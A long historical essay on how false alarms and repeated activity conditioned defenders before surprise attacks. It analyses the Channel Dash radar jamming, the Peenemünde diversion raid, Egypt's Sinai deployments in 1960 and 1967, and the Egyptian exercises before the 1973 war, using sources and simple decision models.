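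Darwin, in northern Australia, also had false alarms before the Japanese bombed it on 19 February 1942. That morning a missionary on Bathurst Island, north of the town, radioed that a large formation of aircraft was passing over. Air force officers received the message about twenty minutes before the sirens sounded, but they knew some American fighters were flying nearby and thought the report might be about these. They might have hesitated even without the earlier false alarms.

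The South Korean army went on alert on 11 June 1950 and lifted the alert at midnight on 23 June. Many soldiers went on weekend leave, and North Korea invaded before dawn on 25 June. The army may have lifted the alert because staying ready was a burden, rather than because it had stopped believing the warnings. An army can't keep its men at their posts indefinitely, and a commander may send them home after two quiet weeks without concluding that the danger is over.

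At Tet, the Vietnamese new year, some communist units attacked on 30 January 1968, a day before the main offensive. The American command cancelled the holiday truce and ordered its troops onto maximum alert, which gave them nearly a day to prepare. But the troops had been through so many such alerts that few treated this one as exceptional, and the main attacks the next night still achieved surprise.

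False alerts plausibly contributed to all four surprises, but each also has other explanations. At Pearl Harbor, American commanders expected Japan to strike farther west, and the Army in Hawaii was guarding mainly against sabotage. At Tet, much of the South Vietnamese army was on leave for the holiday. Because the examples all come from well-known surprises, they only illustrate the cry-wolf effect and cannot test it.

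An attacker might still deliberately cause the kind of false alarms that these defenders suffered by accident. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used research on how people judge probabilities to explain how this could work. People tend to think an event likely if they can easily imagine or remember it. In Heuer's account, watch office staff spend their days rehearsing what an attack would look like, and this watchfulness makes it hard to persuade them that none is coming but fairly easy to provoke an alert. After several alerts come to nothing, the memory of recent false alarms competes with the picture of an attack, and the staff become more sceptical.

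Heuer also gave a reason to distrust collections of famous deceptions. Historians and the public remember successful deceptions and pay little attention to operations without deception, so they overestimate how common deception is.

### Later work on the data

No re-analysis of the false-alert table appears to have been published. Van Vleet came closest when he went back to Whaley's battles to work out how an American division should plan its deceptions. He tabulated the effect of warnings on surprise, and the effect of schedule changes and postponements on the outcome of a battle. Postponed attacks are one source of false alerts, but his list of tables includes none for false alerts themselves. Because he used the same battles, his results also could not correct for the way Whaley had chosen them.

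A newer study, Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus*, examined 40 randomly chosen historical battles and found deception in 30–53% of military operations, compared with earlier estimates of over 80%. The share is 62% in the 224 battles of the 1980 table. The two studies may have defined deception differently, and 40 battles is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that deception is more common in Whaley's collection than in warfare generally.

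Sampling battles at random would not by itself settle the question of false alerts. If false alerts are as common as in the 1980 data, only about five battles in a sample of 40 would have followed them. The sample would also leave out alarms that no battle followed. To measure the cry-wolf effect, a historian would have to start from a list of alerts, including the forgotten ones, and find out whether the defender responded to each and whether an attack followed.

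## Jamming before the Channel Dash and raids before Peenemünde, 1942–1943

Writers on deception usually use two operations of the Second World War to illustrate how a defender gets used to an activity from one day to the next, which counts of battles cannot show. In the usual telling, the Germans gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar until its operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere, and in February 1942 they sent three warships through the English Channel. In the summer of 1943 the British sent small groups of Mosquito bombers to Berlin by the same route night after night, then used one such raid to draw German fighters away from an attack on the rocket station at Peenemünde. Both operations succeeded, but the evidence that they did so because the defenders had grown used to the activity is incomplete for the raids and poor for the jamming.

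### Three versions of the jamming story

The battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* had been in Brest, on the Atlantic coast of occupied France, since 1941, and the RAF kept bombing them. In January 1942 Hitler ordered them home through the Channel, past the British coastal radar. A radar station sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency to drown out the echoes. But operators whose screens suddenly fill with noise will suspect that the enemy is hiding something.

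According to Byford's *Executive Fuller!*, a study of the RAF's part in the operation, General Wolfgang Martini, the head of Luftwaffe signals, got round this by making the jamming longer and stronger in small steps over two weeks. When British watch officers found the noise suspicious, their colleagues dismissed them as "scaremongers". Byford's only reference for this account is a book by Peter Kemp, published in 1975, 33 years after the event.

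Other accounts differ. The U.S. Army wrote in its deception manual that the Germans jammed the stations at the same time every day, and that the operators blamed atmospheric disturbance. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes the noise as rising gradually, but over only three days. The Army's version describes exact repetition, which works differently from gradual growth.

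### Why small steps escape notice

An operator usually judges interference by comparing it with what he saw the day before. Interference varies with the weather, so he has to ignore small changes or he would report something every day. Suppose he reports only rises of more than 10%, and the jammer has to double the interference to hide a ship. The table uses invented figures to show when he would first report, depending on what he compares each day's interference with.

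| Daily increase | Days needed to double | Compared with the day before | Compared with the average of the past week | Compared with the level before jamming began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | Never | Never | Day 5 |
| 5% | 14 | Never | Day 3 | Day 2 |
| 26% | 3 | Day 1 | Day 1 | Day 1 |

Gradually increasing the jamming works only if the operator compares each day's level with the previous day's instead of the first day's. A written record of the original level would expose even a slow increase within a week. Security software that keeps relearning what is normal from recent data can drift in the same way.

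An attacker also has to choose between caution and speed. If the interference had to double, the three-day version of the Channel story would require an increase of about a quarter each day, which operators would probably have noticed. A two-week build-up is more plausible, but it may not be what happened.

### What German and British officers wrote in 1942

German planning papers from the weeks before the breakout fit badly with the story of gradual jamming. On 1 February the Luftwaffe's air fleet in the west planned to start jamming one stretch of coast the night before the ships came through, and a second stretch half an hour before first light. The navy's western command objected on 5 February. It wrote that the British recognised every use of the jammers immediately, so early jamming would only alert them. It wanted the jamming to begin abruptly when the ships were off Fécamp, in Normandy,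 unless the British found them sooner. The next day the two services agreed to do this for the Straits of Dover.

By Byford's dating, Martini's gradual programme should have been about half finished by then. Either the navy did not know about it, which is possible given the rivalry between the services, or it did not think the programme had fooled the British. In April the same naval command described the jamming of 12 February as the first use of jammers against the British radars that watched for ships.

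At an Air Ministry meeting on 23 February, British officers recorded that the jamming on the day of the breakout had lasted from 09:30 to 19:30. They thought it better than any jamming they had met before, though still not a very good attempt. In July the RAF's head of scientific intelligence called it the first jamming that was both sustained and powerful. The Germans probably did some weaker jamming beforehand, and operators may have grown used to it, but neither account describes a planned daily increase. A jump to ten hours of stronger jamming doesn't look like the last of a series of small increases.

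The U.S. Army's version also has a problem. If the Germans had jammed at the same time each day, the jamming would have seemed routine only for the length of the usual session, so ten hours of it would have broken the pattern unless every session had been that long. The manual that gives this version is not a careful source, since it also misreports the 1980 battle statistics, understating how often deception led to surprise without false alerts.

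The official RAF history of the war doesn't support the story that the jamming built up gradually either. In its account of the breakout, *The Struggle at Sea*, the German commander requested jamming for the Straits, and by about 10:20 that morning the stations in Kent had suffered it "intermittently for the last hour or so". *About the Breslau Störsender*, a note on one of the jamming transmitters, says the literature hardly mentions the device, which may be one reason a single account has spread so far. Mr Justice Bucknill's inquiry reported within a month, but the government kept his report secret until 1946. The Luftwaffe's file on its preparations in January and February 1942 survives, and historians could still test the gradual story against it.

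### How much of the delay was due to jamming

The jamming was one of several reasons the British found the ships so late. The times below are mostly from *The Struggle at Sea*.

| British time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:45, 11 February | The ships head out to sea from Brest. The radar-equipped aircraft watching the port do not find them. |
| 00:50, 12 February | The ships cross a second patrol line. Its aircraft has gone home with a broken radar, and nobody has replaced it. |
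| 06:30 | A third patrol returns early because of a fog forecast, before the ships come within its range. |
| About 08:00 | The ships come within range of coastal radar. |
| From 08:30 | Radar stations plot the German fighters above the ships. Fighter Command takes them for an air-sea rescue. |
| 09:00–09:30 | The main jamming begins. |
| 10:20 | Fighter Command sees that the circling fighters are moving up the Channel at 20–25 knots and sends two Spitfires to look. |
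| 10:42 | Group Captain Victor Beamish, on a separate flight, sights the big ships. He keeps radio silence. |
| 11:10 | Beamish lands and reports. |
| 11:25 | All the naval and air commands know. |

The ships were at sea for nearly 13 hours before the alarm reached everyone, or 14 by Byford's count, which starts when they left their moorings. Byford writes that the first patrol was unmanned for three hours after a German night fighter damaged the aircraft, while according to the official history, an aircraft was within radar range of the ships for eight minutes and its operator saw nothing he could identify as a large ship. In both versions the failure happened far from the jammers, and Coastal Command did not tell the other commands how patchy its watch had been.

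The German navy claimed that jamming had hidden the ships for about two and a half hours after they came within radar range. Even if that is right, it accounts for only a fifth of the time they were at sea. According to the RAF, a new radar at Swingate, on the cliffs above Dover, held a solid plot of something moving north-east at 25 knots during the jamming. The radar worked on a wavelength the Germans were not jamming. Its operators reported the plot, but it was at first misinterpreted as air-sea rescue aircraft.

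Some people did suspect that something was wrong. When Wing Commander Constable-Roberts, the air liaison officer at Dover, heard the first reports of unusual activity from the radar stations, he had six Swordfish torpedo bombers armed and brought to immediate readiness. The jamming delayed the alarm that morning, but it also helped to raise it, because No. 11 Group, which controlled the fighters in south-east England, counted the jamming among its reasons for sending another reconnaissance aircraft.

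The German fighters may have conditioned the British more than the jamming did. Between 22 January and 10 February the Luftwaffe flew 450 sorties to rehearse the escort. If British radar operators plotted those flights, they would have had two weeks or more to get used to German fighters over the Channel. Byford treats the flights only as a rehearsal, though, so this is a guess.

The harm done by preconceptions and the burden of staying ready is more certain. On 3 February the Admiralty correctly predicted that the ships were about to come up the Channel, but it expected them to do so in darkness. The British therefore relaxed at dawn, just as the Germans were approaching the Straits. Bomber Command had put 300 aircraft on two hours' notice on 4 February, which meant suspending major raids on Germany. Four days later it asked for them back, and the Admiralty objected. Bomber Command's acting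 commander withdrew 200 anyway, more because he no longer wanted to keep the raids suspended than because he doubted the warning. He put the other 100 on four hours' notice and told nobody outside his command.

The lost hours still weakened the British response. The first bombers did not reach the ships until about 15:00, in low cloud and rain, and only 39 of the 242 sent managed to attack. The Germans shot down all six Swordfish. The only serious damage came from mines, and the ships reached Germany the next morning.

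### Eight Mosquitoes over Berlin

The Germans were developing the V-2 rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. On 15 July 1943 Churchill and his chiefs of staff ordered an attack as soon as the moon and weather allowed. To bomb accurately, the crews would have to fly under a full moon at about 8,000 feet, less than half their usual height, which would make them easy targets for night fighters.

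According to the U.S. Army, the British had been sending Mosquitoes to Berlin along the same route for some time. Each raid drove people in the towns below into their shelters and brought German fighters up over the capital. On the night of 17–18 August eight Mosquitoes flew the route again, and the Germans took them for the vanguard of another attack on Berlin. By the Army's count, they drew 203 fighters there. The RAF lost one Mosquito and 40 of the 597 bombers it sent to Peenemünde (6.7%).

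The eight Mosquitoes over Berlin were only part of the reason for this response. The Luftwaffe sent up its night fighters when hundreds of bombers crossed the Danish coast, and one count gives 213 fighters for the whole night, so the figure of 203 may include some that would have taken off anyway. The German controllers knew that a large raid was coming but not where it was going. The Mosquitoes dropped the coloured markers with which the RAF usually opened a heavy attack, which made Berlin look like the target. Repeated visits had already made Berlin seem a likely destination, but repetition could not have made eight Mosquitoes look like a major raid. If the earlier visits had all been small, repetition alone should have taught the controllers to expect another small one.

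The diversion worked for under two hours. The first Mosquito reached Berlin just before 23:00, and the main bombing began a little after midnight. By the time the third wave arrived, about half an hour later, some of the fighter pilots had realised the mistake and flown north. They shot down about 28 bombers in a quarter of an hour, most of the night's losses. One German post-war account claimed that without the ruse the RAF would have lost another 160 bombers, bringing its losses to a third of the force. The success of the few fighters that arrived makes heavy losses believable, but the estimate depends on the rest finding the bombers just as easily.

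The raids on Berlin also affected people on the ground at Peenemünde. By most accounts, they had learned to disregard the sirens, because the aircraft that set them off had always flown on. Fighter crews kept responding because an alarm that was false for Peenemünde was often true for Berlin, but people under the route learned to stay in bed. They also could not tell from a siren whether eight aircraft were coming or six hundred.

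This probably cost fewer lives than one might expect. The bombers destroyed about three-quarters of the buildings on the scientists' housing estate but killed only about 170 of the 4,000 people there, because the ground was soft and the shelters were well built. Most of the residents must have taken cover in time or been lucky. At least 500 forced labourers died at the nearby Trassenheide camp, which the first wave bombed because of misplaced markers.

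It is also uncertain how far the British planned the repetition for this purpose. The RAF was already flying small raids on German cities to set off the sirens and deprive workers of sleep, and it could exploit this pattern even if no one had Peenemünde in mind when the flights began.

### Slow growth and exact repetition

Gradual increase works by keeping each change too small for the defender to notice, so he never has to explain anything. Exact repetition starts with an event he does notice. He looks into it, finds an innocent or at least familiar explanation, and applies the same explanation the next time. The earlier model, in which each false alarm lowers the estimated chance of attack, fits exact repetition but not gradual increase, which produces no separate alarms to count.

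A log of interference can therefore help a defender, who can compare today's level with last month's and see the growth, but a log of Mosquito raids would only have confirmed that they always went to Berlin. As with staged exercises, the defender needs a sign that occurs only in the real attack. Over the Baltic that sign was the size of the bomber force, which the Germans detected but connected with the wrong city.

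Gradual increase lets the attacker build up to a disturbance far larger than the one he began with, if he has the time and nobody checks the old records. With exact repetition he can begin at full size, but the real operation has to fit inside the usual pattern or happen somewhere else while the pattern continues. Once the pattern breaks, as it did when no heavy raid followed the markers over Berlin, the defender knows something is wrong.

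Repetition can also give a plan away. Before the Channel Dash, the Germans cleared mines from the route at night and in separate sections so that the British would not see a pattern and deduce the course. By 2 March 1942, after the Dash, Coastal Command had told its crews to record and report all suspected jamming of their airborne radar, including interference that they might previously have put down to the weather or a faulty set.

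## Egypt's deployments into Sinai, 1960 and 1967

Egypt twice moved an army into the Sinai peninsula, on Israel's southern border, after reports that Israel was about to attack Syria. In February 1960 Israel called up a few thousand reservists, the two armies watched each other for a few weeks, and the Egyptians withdrew. In May 1967 the Egyptians returned, and on 5 June Israel attacked them. Writers often cite the second deployment as a false alarm that ended in pre-emption, although historians still dispute whether the alarm was false.

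### The Rotem crisis of 1960

Israel captured Sinai in 1956 and then withdrew. *Political Infighting and Its Effect on Deterrence* (Shalom, 2018) describes the American-sponsored understandings that followed, under which Sinai would stay demilitarised and UN troops would stand between Israel and Egypt. Egypt kept only about a brigade of infantry and up to 100 tanks there. But in 1958 Egypt and Syria merged as the United Arab Republic under Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, so trouble on Israel's northern border could now bring an Egyptian army to its southern one.

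On the night of 31 January 1960, after border clashes, Israeli troops raided Syrian positions near the Sea of Galilee. Two weeks later Nasser's government received reports, probably from the Soviet Union, that Israel was massing troops in the north and would attack around 22 February. Most of this was untrue. According to *Who is Responsible for the Outbreak of the 1967 War?* (Barkai, 1999), the commander of the joint Egyptian and Syrian forces warned of a plot against Syria, and on 18 February he ordered Egyptian units to gather near the Suez Canal. Four days later an armoured division and three infantry brigades began moving into Sinai under radio silence.

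Barkai found from Israeli Foreign Ministry documents that until then Israel had expected the tension to stay local. Military intelligence heard early that Egypt was mobilising, but the government delayed the reconnaissance flights that could have confirmed it because it feared raising tension on the border. On 23 February, after an American tip-off, an Israeli aircraft photographed the canal zone, and the photographs showed that the armoured division had left its base. By the next day Israel knew that its 20 to 30 tanks in the south faced about 500 Egyptian tanks and tank destroyers.

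The army's emergency orders were code-named Rotem, which became the name of the crisis. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion refused a mass mobilisation but allowed the army 7,000 reservists. He used censorship to keep the alert out of the newspapers and turned down further flights over Sinai. Israeli diplomats told the United States and the UN that the reports of a planned attack on Syria were wrong. Meanwhile, the air force stood ready to strike the Egyptian columns.

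Ben-Gurion judged that the chance of attack was above the earlier model's threshold for mobilising but below its threshold for striking first. He also kept the response limited enough to sustain for weeks, and quiet enough that it was unlikely to convince the Egyptians that Israel was about to attack.

On 27 February the Egyptian air force resumed its exercises. This suggested that no attack was coming, because a country about to go to war usually needs its aircraft for other things. By 5 March Israel had sent home all but 400 of its reservists, although the Egyptian army was still in Sinai. The Egyptians started to leave on 9 March.

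Israel had not planned to attack Syria, but that day an editorial writer in *Al-Ahram*, a Cairo newspaper close to Nasser, claimed that the deployment had stopped it from doing so. The Egyptians had responded to a false warning, and when no attack came, the warning looked true and the response looked successful. This is the opposite of a self-negating warning, and it gave Nasser a reason to trust the next such report and respond in the same way. The Israelis decided that they could not accept another Egyptian build-up on the border.

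### Another Rotem?

Siman-Tov and Even (2018), in *The Six Day War*, traced how Israeli military intelligence changed its judgement during the 1967 crisis. In the mid-1960s its analysts expected no war before 1970, and they thought Nasser would not go to war with Israel while his army was fighting in Yemen. The union of Egypt and Syria had broken up in 1961, but the two signed a defence pact in November 1966. The general who commanded Israel's southern front said that General Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, thought the pact promised Syria only moral support.

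On 7 April 1967 Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighters, two of them over Damascus. Moshe Dayan, a former chief of staff then in parliament, guessed that Egypt would feel provoked, according to Fanack's *The June War of 1967*. In the second week of May the Soviet Union sent Syria, and apparently Egypt, a false report that Israeli troops were massing near the Syrian border.

Yariv learned that Syria had passed such a claim to Egypt. He knew it was wrong, and since the Syrians had said similar things before, "we did not get excited, and rightly so", as he told intelligence officers that July. He was right about the claim, but he had not allowed for what Nasser might do if he believed it. Siman-Tov and Even call this a mistake of projection, in which the Israelis assumed that the Egyptians and Syrians knew what Israel knew about its own forces.

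Egyptian troops began entering Sinai on 14 May. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli army's chief of operations in 1960 and by then its chief of staff, later wrote that it looked at first like a repeat of Rotem. Yariv's analysts thought the move was meant for defence and deterrence. There is less evidence from the Egyptian side, but in 1992 Jamal Mat'lum, a retired general who headed the Egyptian army's centre for strategic studies, suggested that Egypt's leaders may have imagined a show of force that would end without war, as in 1960.

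One false alarm should reassure a defender only a little. In the earlier model, a defender who has seen one still does best to mobilise and wait, as Israel did.

Egypt's 1960 deployment had been discreet, so Nasser could bring the troops home without explaining himself. In 1967 troops moved in full view of the press, to great enthusiasm across the Arab world, and a quiet withdrawal would have looked like a defeat.

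### From a show of force to an air strike

Nasser ordered the UN troops to leave, and by 19 May they had evacuated Sinai. Shalom notes that Nasser claimed the right to do as he pleased on Egyptian territory. In 1960 Israel had worried that the UN force might leave, but the force had stayed. Now there was nobody between the two armies. On 19 May Yariv told the General Staff that Egypt was ready for military escalation, whether or not it had planned one from the beginning. The Egyptians had also moved bombers forward into Sinai and photographed the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona from the air.

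Rabin replied that he would now discuss the possibilities by how dangerous they were instead of how likely. That is a good rule for deciding whether to prepare but a poor one for deciding whether to strike first, because an unnecessary strike still starts a war.

On 23 May Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat, to Israeli ships. Yariv's staff had considered a closure possible on 19 May but rated it less likely on 22 May after receiving new information. The Israeli army and public took the closure as a declaration of war. Levi Eshkol, the prime minister and defence minister, still held back because he feared that the world would see Israel as the aggressor and hoped that the United States would resolve the crisis. In the model, this corresponds to a higher chance of attack but a penalty for striking first that was still high.

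Yariv told the General Staff on 28 May that he had failed to foresee any of this, and that Nasser was now willing to attack. Two days later King Hussein of Jordan signed a defence pact with Nasser. Yariv was alarmed, but the Foreign Ministry replied that there had been such pacts before, which is how a defender conditioned by false alarms reasons. Yariv thought the earlier pacts were a poor guide because this one came in the middle of a worsening crisis. His analysts also believed that Hussein had signed because Israel looked weak.

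Meanwhile, staying ready disrupted Israel far more than Egypt. According to an essay on the website of Uri Avnery, an Israeli journalist who sat in parliament at the time, Nasser could move regular divisions around without disturbing life in Egypt, whereas Israel had to empty its offices, factories and coffee shops to fill its army. Israel called up 7,000 men in 1960, and in 1967 its forces grew to about 264,000, nearly a tenth of the population.

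On 31 May Yariv's research department wrote a paper on what would happen if Israel waited another two or three weeks. The department expected Egypt to bring in more forces, including troops from Yemen, and to receive Soviet equipment. The Egyptian air force would become better at attacking and at surviving an attack, so each day of delay would reduce Israel's chance of winning control of the air. Waiting would also harm Israel's prestige and make the Americans less willing to help. On 2 June Yariv presented the paper to ministers and told them not to regard the United States as a barrier to quick action.

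Each of these arguments changes the thresholds, even if the chance of attack stays the same. The table uses invented figures to show how. As in the earlier model, an attack on an unprepared defender causes a loss of 100.

| Stage | Cost of striking first | Cost of staying mobilised | Loss if attacked while mobilised | Mobilising is best when the chance of attack is | Strike first when it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
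| Mid-May: Israel expects a short crisis and American opposition to a strike | 45 | 5 | 40 | Above 8% | Never |
| Late May: the crisis drags on and Israel waits for American help | 45 | 10 | 40 | 17% to 88% | Above 88% |
| Early June: no end in sight, a stronger enemy, less fear of American opposition | 35 | 15 | 50 | 30% to 40% | Above 40% |

An Israeli minister who put the chance of attack at one half throughout would have waited in May and voted for war in June. By June, staying mobilised was the best choice for only a very narrow range of estimates of that chance. Egypt could bring this about without any further threat by leaving its army where it was.

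Dayan became defence minister on 1 June. On 4 June he told the cabinet that he saw obvious preparations for an immediate attack on Israel. Yariv reported that Egypt thought a military confrontation inevitable and that commandos and Iraqi forces had arrived in Jordan. A majority of ministers voted for military action to break the "stranglehold" around Israel and to "prevent the imminent attack". The Israeli air force struck the next morning.

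Azure (2003), an Israeli journal, describes a view common in Israel at the time that Eshkol's wavering had delayed the attack and raised Israel's losses, and that the United States would have supported an earlier attack just as fully. The claim about American support is doubtful. Eshkol had feared American disapproval, and the weeks he gave Washington to try to resolve the crisis probably made it easier for the United States to accept an Israeli attack.

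### Did Nasser mean to attack?

Karsh (2017), a historian of the Middle East, denies that the 1967 war was an accident. He accepts that particular events decided its timing, but attributes it generally to the Arab rejection of a Jewish state. Eurozine's *1967* presents it as a war of miscalculation. According to that account, almost everyone at the time believed that Egypt intended to destroy Israel, but Israel was clearly the stronger side and had probably exaggerated the threat in public to obtain American weapons. Siman-Tov and Even think that most of the governments involved did not want a war, and doubt that one would have broken out if those governments had had accurate intelligence.

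Historians also disagree about who was in charge. Tikvah's *Fabricating the History of the Six-Day War* (2017) describes a history that blames the generals in both countries and portrays Nasser and Eshkol as too weak to restrain them. The Israeli intelligence historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who reviewed the book, found many factual errors in it.

The evidence on whether Nasser wanted war is mixed, partly because he seems to have changed his mind. Rabin told *Le Monde* in 1968 that the two divisions sent on 14 May were too few for an offensive, and that he did not think Nasser had wanted war. The historian Benny Morris holds that Nasser checked the Soviet report, found it false and went ahead anyway, which suggests that he wanted some kind of confrontation. Closing the straits was a much bigger risk, because Israel had said for ten years that it would treat this as a cause for war. The historian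 Michael Oren describes an Egyptian plan for an air strike on Israel on 27 May, which Nasser cancelled at the last moment. By his own account, Nasser told his officers on 2 June to expect an Israeli attack within days.

If Oren is right, an Egyptian attack was a real possibility in late May, but probably not on 5 June. Yariv complained at the time that Nasser changed his intentions "like suits", and after the war he said he still did not know whether Nasser had meant to escalate from the start.

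The deployment could also hurt Israel without an attack. Israel's southern commander saw three possible uses for it. The Egyptians could invade and cut off the Negev desert, wait for an Israeli attack and stop it at their defence lines, or stay in Sinai and exhaust Israel without a war. The last is the case of the hostile neighbour who keeps raising alarms to make the defender spend money. Proving that Nasser had no plan to attack would not have ended that pressure.

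### Pre-emptive or preventive?

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, uses the US Department of Defense's definitions. A pre-emptive war begins with an attack based on "incontrovertible evidence" that the enemy is about to attack. A preventive war is one that a state starts because it believes that conflict is inevitable, though not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. Scholars also count attacks meant to stop the balance of power from shifting as preventive.

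Moshe Yaalon, a former Israeli defence minister, gives the usual Israeli account in a 2018 essay from INSS, a security research institute in Tel Aviv. Israel was only about 14 kilometres wide at its narrowest point, its leaders felt that its existence was in danger, and they launched a pre-emptive air attack after diplomacy failed. The cabinet's reference to an imminent attack fits this account. But the research paper of 31 May is an argument for preventive war, since it rests almost entirely on what Israel would lose by waiting. In 1982 Menachem Begin, who had been in the 1967 cabinet, said that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him.

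In the model, a defender pre-empts when its estimate of the chance of attack rises above the upper threshold, and fights a preventive war when waiting becomes so harmful that the threshold falls to the estimate. In 1967 Israel's estimate rose and its threshold fell. Whether the war counts as pre-emptive therefore depends on whether it is judged by what Israel could prove or by what its ministers believed. The evidence of a coming attack was well short of incontrovertible, but many ministers probably expected one soon.

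### How often alarms lead to pre-emption

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 and counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked in the near future. He found three, or 4.5%: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War. Even in these cases, he argued, fear of attack was not the only motive. He also thought that governments hold back from striking first because of the political cost, as Israel did in 1973.

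Bargaining theory also predicts that preemptive wars are rare. Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* explains that war is costly for both sides, so there is usually some settlement that each would prefer to war. The advantage of striking first rules out every such settlement only if it outweighs the costs of war, which rarely happens. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of possible settlements and can contribute to a war that starts for other reasons.

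Reiter's three cases are open to dispute. Historians have argued for a century about whether Germany in 1914 feared an imminent attack or wanted to fight Russia before it grew stronger. The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in 1992 that Mao would probably have fought in Korea even if American forces had stopped short of the Chinese border, because he feared their long-term presence there. If that is right, China's motive was closer to prevention.

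Lindley's figure is much higher. He estimated that 29% of the 79 major interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 were pre-emptive, preventive or both, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding rules. The share was 15–18% before 1900 and 30–39% after 1945. His estimate is compatible with Reiter's because he could not count pre-emptive wars separately. His databases don't record how soon the attacker expected to be attacked. If Reiter's count of three pre-emptive wars is right, about 20 of Lindley's roughly 23 wars were preventive.

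Lindley reached his estimate by assuming that when a state content with the existing order attacks one that wants to change it, the war is almost certainly pre-emptive or preventive. His figure may be too high, because a content state can also go to war for other reasons, such as an alliance. But he found that these attackers had, on average, less than half the power of their targets, while other attackers had at least twice as much. This supports his assumption, since states rarely attack a stronger opponent unless they are afraid.

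Neither count measures how often a false alarm provokes an attack, because both cover only wars. One of Lindley's databases covers about 2,300 disputes in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Three pre-emptive wars would be about one for every 770 disputes. Few of the disputes can have involved a convincing alarm of attack, so the risk per alarm must be higher. It is probably still low, but the First World War is a reason not to dismiss it.

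Lists of wars leave out cases like the British invasion scare of 1916. That August, British naval intelligence under Captain Reginald Hall spread rumours that Britain was about to land troops in Belgium. The Germans believed them and sent troops to the Belgian coast. Other British authorities, unaware of the ruse, learned of the German movements and feared a German invasion of England. Their estimate was reasonable, since the troops were real and stood opposite the English coast, but a rumour from their own side had prompted the deployment. Britain and Germany were already at war, so the scare could not start one. In peacetime, such a scare could have led Britain to mobilise, which would have confirmed the Germans' own fears in their eyes.

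Invasion rumours spread in Germany too. The Auckland Star's *Wilhelmshaven Excited* (1916) reprinted a report from *The Times* that on 11 September people in the German naval port had heard that great events were coming and all civilians would have to leave. They apparently thought Germany was about to invade England, which the military authorities denied. Nothing in the report connects this to Hall's rumours.

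In 1916 the British misread the German movements because they did not know what their own naval intelligence had done. In 1967 the Israelis knew they had no troops massed against Syria, so they failed to see why Egypt might act as if they had. Siman-Tov and Even conclude that intelligence services should study how an enemy sees their country's forces, even when the enemy is wrong, and that revealing true information can sometimes stop an escalation. Ben-Gurion's diplomats tried the latter in 1960, but it is unclear whether the UN passed their message to Cairo.

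## Egypt's exercises on the Suez Canal, 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, the Jewish day of fasting. The Egyptian army crossed the Suez Canal from positions it had taken up for an autumn exercise. Israeli observers had watched the troops, guns and bridging equipment arrive, and military intelligence attributed the movement to the exercise. Accounts of conditioning often use the attack as their main example. Egypt used the exercise as cover, but Israeli intelligence had other reasons to think war unlikely, and these may have mattered more.

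### Exercises, call-ups and a limited war

Israel had held the east bank of the canal since the 1967 war. According to the historian Tal Tovy's chapter on 1973 in *Weaving the Tangled Web* (Rein, 2018), the Egyptian army held exercises every spring and autumn from 1968 under the code name Tahrir ("liberation").

Writers often say that Egypt mobilised about twenty times in 1973 alone. Egypt held two Tahrir exercises a year, or eleven at most from 1968 to the spring of 1973, so the figure can't refer to those and is probably a count of smaller reservist call-ups. The name of the October exercise, Tahrir 41, doesn't settle the matter, because reaching 41 at that rate would take twenty years. Israeli intelligence knew the exercises well and had the outline of Tahrir 41 in advance.

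*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) claims that Egypt began the exercises in order to get Israel used to yearly surges of troops. This is doubtful for the early ones. Egypt's army had lost the east bank and would have practised crossing anyway, and President Anwar Sadat did not settle on the war he eventually fought until October 1972. More likely, planners exploited an existing training programme, as the RAF could exploit its small raids on German cities. They had a precedent in the Soviet Union's 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia, which was launched under cover of manoeuvres.

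Sadat's plan of October 1972 was to use a large army to take only a strip 8 to 12 kilometres wide along the east bank. The army would hold it under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and use anti-tank weapons to stop the Israeli armour. But Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it could strike targets deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The Israelis later called this belief the Concept.

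Sadat had ordered a study of Israeli security thinking, which his staff based on press interviews with Israeli leaders. The resulting deception plan, Operation Spark, reinforced the Concept. A special team planted stories about badly maintained equipment, quarrels between Egypt and Syria, and plans to pressure Israel with Arab oil instead of war. From June 1973 Sadat also softened his speeches. Tovy thinks it is impossible to tell whether Egypt's talks with the Americans that year were part of the deception, and Sadat kept the secret from his own foreign minister.

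### The war scares of December 1972 and spring 1973

In November 1972 sources of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* summarises the two meetings that followed. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". David Elazar, the chief of staff, agreed but wanted to prepare anyway, because Sadat sometimes did illogical things. Prime Minister Golda Meir said of war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

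Within weeks, news arrived that Sadat had backed away from the plan for the time being. The Mossad's sources seem to have correctly reported an order that was then not carried out, as did the informant who passed on Hitler's dates in the winter of 1939–40.

New reports in April 1973 pointed to an attack around mid-May, and Egypt was moving artillery and bridging equipment to the canal. On 24 April Zeira told the government that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, according to minutes quoted in Shalom's *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War*. The Israeli army still went on alert, code-named Blue-White. It formed a new armoured division, moved emergency depots closer to the front and revised its plan for fighting on two fronts. No attack came, and the army relaxed.

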